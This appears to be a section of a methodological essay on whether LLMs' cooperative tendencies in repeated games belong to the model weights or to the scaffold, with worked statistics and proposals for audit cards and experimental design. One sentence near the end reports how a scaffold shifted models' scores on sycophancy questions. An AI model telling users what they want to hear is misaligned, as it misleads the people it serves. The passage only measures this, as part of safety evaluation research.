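The most direct evidence for dispositions in the weights comes from changing the model while keeping the scaffold constant. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026) had ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters play five games against each other. Each pairing played a single round 300 times, without seeing earlier rounds.

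In Chicken, one of the games, each player dares or swerves, and both get their worst result if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. The models had no information about their opponents, so the difference must come from the weights. It also affected their scores, which were 69.6 out of 100 for the 8B model and about 87 for the other two.

Mammadli and colleagues summarized each model with seven scores, such as how often it chose to dare and how far it restricted output to keep prices high in a market game. Two underlying dimensions, which they interpret as competitiveness and trust, captured 69% of the differences between models. With only ten models, two dimensions would capture more than half of the variation even if the seven scores were random and unrelated, so the 69% is weaker evidence for these dimensions than it sounds. Some scores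 also overlap by definition. For example, one counts how often a model chooses to hunt a stag with its partner, and another counts how often both players do.

The experiment used one standard setup for each game, so it shows that the weights matter but not that the tendency would persist under a different prompt. For example, a model that always picks the first option listed could appear to prefer risk if the risky option came first.

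Fine-tuning provides a second kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues trained an adapter for Mistral-7B that kept the model's cooperation high at every history window in three of their four games, with the scaffold unchanged.

The strongest evidence that a strategy belongs to the model itself would be a mechanism inside the model that produces it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) looked for one in four older models: Llama-3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Each model played 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself. When the prompt asked for a move without reasoning, the three larger models cooperated in every round and Llama-3-8B defected in nearly all.

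Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to see how Llama-3-8B reached its choice. This technique converts a model's activations after each layer into the choice it would make if that layer were the last. Up to layer 23 of 32, the model leaned toward defection. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% at layer 30, and the last layer lowered it to 39%. Llama-3-70B showed a similar late rise, but its last layers lowered the probability only to 82%.

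They also found a direction in the activations of Llama-3-8B that controls whether the model cooperates. Fixing its strength at different values in a single layer moved the probability of cooperation between 0% and 92.5%. This is causal evidence, but only for the smallest model. When they derived the direction again from fresh prompts, they got an almost unrelated one, and fixing its strength in the same way had little effect.

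The late rise toward cooperation is stronger in the version of Llama-3-8B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Cooperation reaches about 99% in that version, and no later layer reduces it. The tendency may therefore come from the human text in the original training data, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest.

### A disposition that depends on two words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt step by step without changing the game's structure. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it, and the figures are the first player's cooperation rates.

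| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma and states its equilibrium | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral description of the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves called "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

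The larger models cooperated almost all the time when the moves were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the names changed, both the steady cooperation and the late rise inside Llama-3-8B disappeared.

This is compatible with a disposition in the weights. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because fragility is a tendency to break under certain conditions. Similarly, these models may have a disposition to cooperate when a prompt contains the word "cooperate". But that disposition is much narrower than a cooperative character, and it might not affect behavior in a price negotiation that never uses the word.

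The internal evidence also fits the behavior less well than the paper suggests. Llama-3-8B went from 2% cooperation to 51% when the description became neutral, although its internal readings hardly changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that the final readings rank three of the models in the same order as their behavior does when the models reason step by step. Their results contradict this, because Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative reading but defected in almost every round when it reasoned first.

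One paper concludes that "a word-triggered circuit rather than missing competence" suppresses equilibrium play. But the models did not show much competence without the trigger words either. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% and Llama-3-70B in none.

### The whole system as the player

The case for crediting the whole system starts from the definition of a strategy as a rule that gives a move for every possible history. The weights contain no such rule, because they take text as input, and the scaffold decides what text a history becomes. If M is the model and h the scaffold, the strategy is

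strategy(history) = M(h(history)).

With a history window of zero, h maps every history to almost the same text. With a window of 80, the same weights produce a different strategy. An opponent only plays against the weights and h together, and terms such as "best reply" and "exploitability" also apply to that combination.

A scaffold can also give the system abilities that the weights could not have on their own. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. They ran a small model inside a search procedure, recorded every step, and trained a "student" model of the same size on the records. The student then had to solve the problems without the search procedure.

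In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, the model with one search scaffold solved about 99% of the puzzles. The students solved far fewer. More training, more records and different record formats did not close the gap.

The same thing happened with a pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics. It solved about 31% of problems alone and 43.6% with a scaffold that made 85 calls and combined the answers. The student solved about 36%. A student based on a 4-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller model with its scaffold. Gai and colleagues also narrowed or closed the gap on other tasks by letting the student reason for longer or by using a simpler scaffold.

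They then prove that some of these gaps are unavoidable for a certain kind of student. Their example is the problem of deciding whether any route leads from one place to another on a map of one-way streets.

1. Checking whether a street connects two given places only requires looking it up. The scaffold asks the model these small questions, keeps a list of the places it has reached, and extends the list until it finds the destination or runs out of streets. With N places, this takes at most N² questions.
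2. The student has to answer from the whole map. Circuits with a fixed number of layers, from a class called TC⁰, can simulate a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that has a fixed depth.
3. A short chain of thought doesn't help. If the student writes c·log₂ n symbols from an alphabet of V symbols, where n is the length of the input, it can produce only V^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ V) different texts. This number grows slowly enough for a circuit of the same class to check all the texts at once.
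4. Finding out whether a route exists is as hard as any problem in a class called NL. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem in NL. If they are right, no student of this kind can answer correctly for every map.

Most of the credit in the proof belongs to the scaffold, because the model only looks up streets, which a database could do. The scaffold resembles the dice-playing code that left Qwen-3.5-4B almost nothing to decide. The proof also concerns what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, and none of the tasks was a game against another player. Tit-for-tat needs no search, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model following it without help.

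The main weakness of crediting the whole system is that results from one system are hard to apply to another. If every new prompt creates a new player, an experiment with one negotiation agent provides no evidence about the next agent built on the same weights. Crediting the whole system also doesn't help a developer identify which part to replace when an agent behaves badly.

### A disposition as a pattern of responses

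Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether stable traits or situations explain human behavior. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) summarizes the debate, including experiments in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful. Some defenders of traits responded by defining a person's character as how they behave in each kind of situation.

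*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by how often the model cooperates after each possible result of the previous round.

| Model from | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Anthropic | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
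| Google (Gemini) | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% |

The three models would look almost identical in a game without defections. The differences appear only after a defection, when the Gemini model rarely cooperated and the Anthropic model usually did. Similarly, the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested always cooperated with each other, but any of them paired with Llama-3-8B soon defected in nearly every round, so their cooperation with each other was conditional.

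A pattern of responses can cover scaffolds in the same way. Liu and colleagues' data on the traveler's dilemma allow a simple test with two models and two history windows. The table gives the percentage of moves in which each model made the highest claim.

| Model | Window 2 | Window 80 | Average | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88.9 | 8.0 | 48.45 | 80.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70.3 | 35.3 | 52.8 | 35.0 |
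| Average | 79.6 | 21.65 | | |

Three differences summarize these four numbers:

- between the models, 52.8 − 48.45 ≈ 4 points
- between the windows, 79.6 − 21.65 ≈ 58 points
- between the two declines, 80.9 − 35.0 ≈ 46 points

Which model is more cooperative depends on the window. Qwen is ahead by 18.6 points at window 2, and Gemma is ahead by 27.3 at window 80. This 46-point shift measures how much more strongly Qwen reacts to the longer window. A single cooperativeness score for each model would not show the shift, because the two models' averages are almost equal.

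*MedicalHarness* (2026) generalizes this calculation by splitting the variation in scores into the model, the scaffold, the interaction between the two, and random differences between runs. By this method, the window accounts for 86% of the variation in the four averages, the interaction for 13.5% and the model for only 0.5%.

Gemma's average at window 80 has a standard error of roughly 10 points because its results varied a lot between the three runs. The four-point difference between the models could easily be chance, but the reversal is probably real, since Gemma's lead at window 80 is more than twice the standard error.

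The reversal also depends on the measure and on another part of the scaffold:

| Measure | Qwen, window 2 | Qwen, window 80 | Gemma, window 2 | Gemma, window 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest claims, with written reasoning | 88.9% | 8.0% | 70.3% | 35.3% |
| Points per round, with written reasoning | 4.85 | 3.97 | 4.47 | 3.34 |
| Highest claims, without written reasoning | 96.8% | 85.2% | 100% | 100% |

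Qwen earned more than Gemma at both windows because its copies mostly settled on the second-highest claim. Without written reasoning, Gemma made more of the highest claims at both windows. The ranking reverses only if the models write out their reasoning and the experimenter counts just the highest claim as cooperation.

As these results show, treating a disposition as a pattern preserves facts that an average hides, but the pattern grows with every component and measure that someone adds. Nobody can test every scaffold, and past results can't be used to predict behavior under a new one unless they follow some regularity.

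### Why capability is easier to attribute

A capability is what a system can do, and a disposition (or "propensity") is what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Different scaffolds are then different attempts to get the model to succeed, and the best result sets a minimum:

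capability of M ≥ the highest score of M with any scaffold tested.

GPT-5.2 reached agreement in 25 of 45 negotiations when it kept notes and in none when it didn't. Its failures without notes don't show that it can't reach agreement in these negotiations, because it did so with notes. Results with any one scaffold therefore show only the minimum the model can do, and testing it with another scaffold can only raise that minimum or leave it unchanged.

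A model's best score across setups sets a minimum for its ability only under two conditions. First, the experimenter has to repeat the winning setup on new games, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Second, the scaffold must not supply the skill itself. If a solver picks every move, the score reflects the solver's ability, and the minimum applies to the whole system rather than the model.

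Scaffolds may also matter less when a task has a correct answer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark that tested three models with three scaffolds, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run solved its task, the scaffold 0.3%, and the task's difficulty 32%.

For a disposition, no score is the best one. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this mathematically. In the usual model of test results, a higher capability always raises the chance of success. They propose that a propensity leads to success only within a band:

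P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band. The constants A and a make success certain in the middle of the band and about 50% likely at its limits. If no amount of the trait is too much, u is infinite, so the last factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the usual one for capability.

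Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. On their scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With the basic slope of the curve set to 1, the formula gives a model at −1 a 100% chance of choosing correctly, one at 1 a 54% chance, and one at 3 a 4% chance. A model at −10 would also fail because it would take too much risk.

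Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the propensities of six families of models in either direction and measured how far each moved. The estimated propensity, θ, therefore describes a model in a particular condition. It was still useful within that limit, because propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on others.

To measure a single value for a model's disposition, a researcher would need a neutral scaffold. A prompt without history, notes or persona makes reciprocity impossible, which favors defection in many games. The settings of a popular product aren't neutral either, since its developers chose them for their own purposes. Testing more scaffolds doesn't bring the researcher closer to a true value, because each new result can widen the range between the lowest and highest cooperation rates but can't narrow it.

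Averaging over scaffolds doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on which scaffolds are included. Averaged over windows of 2 and 80 rounds, Gemma made the highest claim about 4 percentage points more often than Qwen. Averaged over all nine windows that Liu and colleagues tested, the difference was about 11 points (59.7% to 49.1%).

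## What evidence would justify a claim about the model?

Broader claims need more evidence. The claim "GPT-5.2 is cooperative" covers every scaffold, game and opponent, even if the experiment tested only one of each. The table orders claims by scope, using the prisoner's dilemma results of Ye and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
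| This system did this | With a prose persona, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds | Repeated runs, and a description of the scaffold that lets someone else rebuild it |
| This model does this under these scaffolds | GPT-5.2 cooperates in over 90% of rounds with a prose or table persona and in about a quarter with a bulleted one | The same weights in every named scaffold, with all other conditions unchanged |
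| This model tends to do this | GPT-5.2 is cooperative | Scaffolds sampled from a stated set, several games and opponents, and a correct prediction about a scaffold that played no part in forming the claim |

Claims often go beyond this evidence. Affonso drew conclusions about the strategic dispositions of frontier models from a single trial per combination of model and game. Affonso acknowledges that this limits the precision of each model's estimate, and that the dispositions may not carry over to conversations with real money at stake.

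People also use claims for different purposes. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* calls for modest checks for simulations used only to suggest hypotheses, stronger checks for those used to explain why something happens, and the strongest for those used to guide policy.

### Disclosing the scaffold

Even the narrowest claim is hard to check if nobody knows what the scaffold was. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scores on long tasks can't support comparisons between models unless researchers disclose the harness. They want every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card" with seven parts. For a repeated game, the card might record the following:

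| Part | Example for a repeated game |
|---|---|
| Execution | Limits on time and number of steps |
| Tools | A calculator, with its description and error messages |
| Context | The history window, summaries and persistent memory |
| Scheduling | When the model reflects, and when the code retries a call |
| Observability | Which logs the researchers keep |
| Verification | How the code reads replies and checks them |
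| Governance | Which actions need permission |

The card doesn't require the full text of the prompts, although the layout of a persona can change cooperation by 75 points. A card for games should add the prompts, the payoffs, the opponent and the share of unreadable replies. Pechon-Elkins and Chun released their transcripts with a record of which moves came from valid replies, so others can repeat their corrections.

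No rule enforces these proposals. Huyut also wants evaluators to report the harness, and notes that US guidance on how banks should manage model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI.

### TRAILS: what to vary

To claim that a result holds under several scaffolds, researchers have to decide what to vary. Ye and colleagues introduced a checklist for this, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), in May 2026 and expanded it in October. Its eight design items change the simulated system, and its five representation items change only how that system is presented to the model.

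| Item | Example of a change in a repeated game |
|---|---|
| **Design** | |
| Model substrate | Another model, or another temperature |
| Agent specification | A persona with different goals |
| Internal state and cognition | A reflection step, or a rule for updating beliefs |
| Memory and temporality | A window of 80 rounds instead of two |
| Interaction protocol | Players move in turn instead of simultaneously |
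| Intervention design | A moderator steps in after a defection |
| Environment structure | A different network of who meets whom |
| Population and scale | 100 players instead of two |
| **Representation** | |
| Representational format | A persona as a list instead of prose |
| Instruction hierarchy | The same rules in the system prompt or in a later message |
| Linguistic framing | Moves called "Circle" and "Square" |
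| Context representation | The same history as a table or a story |
| Interaction sequencing | The other player's name comes first in the prompt |

Ye and colleagues designed TRAILS for simulations of human society, where the choice of model is one of several things that might distort the result. A claim about a model requires keeping the weights fixed while the other items vary. TRAILS has no item for tools such as solvers or for measurement, including what the code does with unreadable replies. It also includes the history window twice, classifying "last-k memory" as a design change and showing the last three turns instead of the full history as a representation change.

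### The Social Simulation Audit Card

The audit card turns the checklist into five steps:

1. State the claim and what must stay true for it to survive, such as the direction of an effect or its size within a tolerance.
2. Match each planned change to a TRAILS item, and decide whether it is "context-relevant", meaning that it has a counterpart in human behavior or social theory.
3. Before seeing any results, register the baseline, the alternatives, the models and the number of runs, and list what the audit leaves out.
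4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and whether the claim survived.
5. Give a verdict and limit the claim to match it.

An audit of a claim can reach four verdicts. The claim is robust if it holds under every change and there is enough data to be sure. It is scope-limited if it holds under only some of the context-relevant conditions, and implementation-sensitive if a supposedly irrelevant choice overturns it. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

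Here is a short card for GPT-5.2. The results and relevance labels come from Ye and colleagues, who set no tolerance. The ten-point tolerance is an assumption for this example.

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperate at a stable rate over ten rounds. The claim survives if no change moves the rate by more than 10 points. |
| Changes | Persona format (irrelevant), game framing (relevant), memory format (irrelevant) |
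| Registered plan | Prose persona and standard framing as the baseline, with 30 runs per condition |
| Left out | Window length, longer games, tools, other opponents |
| Results | List persona −75.2 points, table persona −1.2; moral framing +19.3, risk framing +4.7; memory format at most 6.2 between any two versions |
| Verdict | Implementation-sensitive, because the list persona breaks the claim. Any narrower claim should also name the framing. |

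The effect of memory format is statistically significant but within the tolerance, so it doesn't count against the claim. It would if the tolerance were five points, so researchers need to set the tolerance before they see the results.

The verdict also depends on whether the auditor labels a condition relevant or irrelevant. In their social media simulation, Ye and colleagues classify memory length as irrelevant. If an auditor did the same for GPT-OSS-20B, whose cooperation collapsed with longer memory windows, a claim of stable cooperation would be implementation-sensitive. If the auditor considered memory length relevant, the claim would be scope-limited. A simpler test for a claim about a model is whether it includes the condition, such as memory length.

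### A design for testing a disposition

Zhang and colleagues set the minimum for separating the model's effects from the scaffold's at two models and two scaffolds, with every model running in every scaffold. A claim that a model generally tends to do something needs more scaffolds, which researchers should draw from those in real use. They could list the open-source agent frameworks and published game-playing agents available on a certain date and pick some at random.

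The analysis should treat each run as one observation. Thirty runs of a ten-round game between two copies produce 600 moves. If half of them are cooperative and all are independent, the cooperation rate has a standard error of 2 points. But if every run settles into complete cooperation or complete defection, there are only 30 independent observations and the standard error is 9 points.

Scripted players show whether the game allows the outcome at all. If a model never reaches agreement, the rules may be the reason. Andric ruled this out by using scripted players that concede. A small pilot can show that the tasks are too easy to reveal differences. In Huyut's first pilot, the models handled at least 97% of cases correctly in every harness, so Huyut made the tasks harder before the main experiment.

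In the last part of the design, the researchers hold out one scaffold. They describe each model's disposition using the other scaffolds, write down a prediction of how it will behave under the held-out one, and only then run that scaffold. The prediction should be more accurate than a guess that ignores which model is playing.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's bluffing game illustrates why a claim about the model has to be tested with a new scaffold. A single bluffing rate fitted to each model predicted held-out choices at least as well as every equilibrium-based alternative they tried. But when the prompt changed from a story to academic language, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by 59 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's hardly changed. Each model's story rate therefore predicted its academic rate no better than the average of the two models' story rates did. Both predictions were off by about 30 points on average,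 though with only two models this is an illustration.

A held-out test can also succeed. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) ranked models by their estimated lasting advantage on nine agent benchmarks, then compared that ranking with four other benchmarks. Agreement averaged 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings, versus 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. The test held out benchmarks but not scaffolds, and three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models.

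### What 1,800 runs can detect

Suppose that four models each play three games in five scaffolds, with 30 runs per combination:

4 × 5 × 3 × 30 = 1,800 runs.

Four of the scaffolds, with 1,440 runs, serve to form the claims, and the fifth, with 360, tests them.

The confidence interval that Ye and colleagues give for GPT-5.2's 75-point drop implies a standard error of about 6.4 points for a difference between two conditions. With that standard error, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 19 points, which is enough to find large effects of a scaffold on one model in one game. Two models' reactions to the same change would have to differ by about 26 points for the experiment to show that one reacts more strongly. Smaller interactions would usually be missed. Huyut ran 3,120 episodes and still couldn't establish whether scaffold effects differed between models.

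The design also allows 120 comparisons between pairs of scaffolds, ten for each model in each game. If scaffolds had no effect, about six of these would still look significant at the 5% level, so the analysis has to correct for the number of tests.

More runs can't make up for having few scaffolds. A simplified version of the formula that Hardy and colleagues use, with runs in place of tasks, shows why:

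reliability = M / (M + I/s + R/(s × r)).

Reliability is the share of the variation in the models' measured averages that reflects lasting differences between them. M is the variance of those lasting differences, I is the variance from models reacting differently to scaffolds, R is the variance between runs, s is the number of scaffolds and r is the number of runs in each. Suppose that the standard deviations behind M, I and R are 15, 20 and 25 points. For one game, the formula gives:

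| Scaffolds | Runs in each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.84 |

Doubling the number of scaffolds greatly strengthens the evidence for a claim about the model, even with the same total number of runs, whereas doing ten times as many runs with the same scaffolds barely strengthens it. Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real benchmarks, where even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1.

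Testing five scaffolds can also miss rare failures. If one scaffold in ten makes a cooperative model defect, a random sample of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including no such scaffold.

A smaller grid can mislead even if it crosses every model with every scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o in four scaffolds, on 15 customer-service tasks with one attempt per task. GPT-4o tied with Haiku in one scaffold, tied with Sonnet in another and came last in a third. But in three of the four scaffolds, Sonnet led Haiku by one task, so chance could easily explain much of the change in rankings.

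### Objections

Testing many scaffolds costs money, though the expense can be modest. In a ten-round game between two copies of a model, 1,800 runs take at least 36,000 model calls, and reflection or prediction steps add more. Those runs cover only one opponent per game, and adding four scripted opponents would bring the total to 9,000 runs. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks, twice each, and reported a total cost of about $216. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each of their nine benchmarks would rank models fairly reliably for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. The work of getting every model to run in every scaffold may be harder to reduce. Ye and colleagues reply that researchers can check the choices most likely to undermine their claim and say which ones they left unchecked.

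A more serious problem is that there is no agreed population of scaffolds, and the choice of scaffolds can determine the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness accounted for nearly eight times as much variance as the model. But they chose three models with almost equal coding scores and built three harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate, which favors a larger share for the harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds, and found that the scaffold explained just 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. Yet on the same questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a scaffold that splits a question among several calls lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

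Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has standardized which harnesses to sample. Until someone does, researchers can publish the list they drew from and limit their claim to the harnesses on it. The claim would then be honest but not general, since many commercial scaffolds are private and new ones keep appearing.

Some evaluators would avoid the problem by testing only the system people will use. Huyut recommends that banks validate the model and harness as a pair, and Gringras also concludes that safety testing has to cover each configuration. Reliability estimates support this approach. Hardy and colleagues estimate reliability at 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of complete systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

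This objection is right for a company deciding whether to release one negotiation agent, and testing the model in other scaffolds adds little. Zhang and colleagues accept the point about deployment but reply that a comparison between models still has to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A developer choosing a model for an agent that doesn't exist yet has no complete system to test. The company with the finished agent will also need to test again whenever it changes the prompts or the memory, and the other negotiator's scaffold can change without notice.
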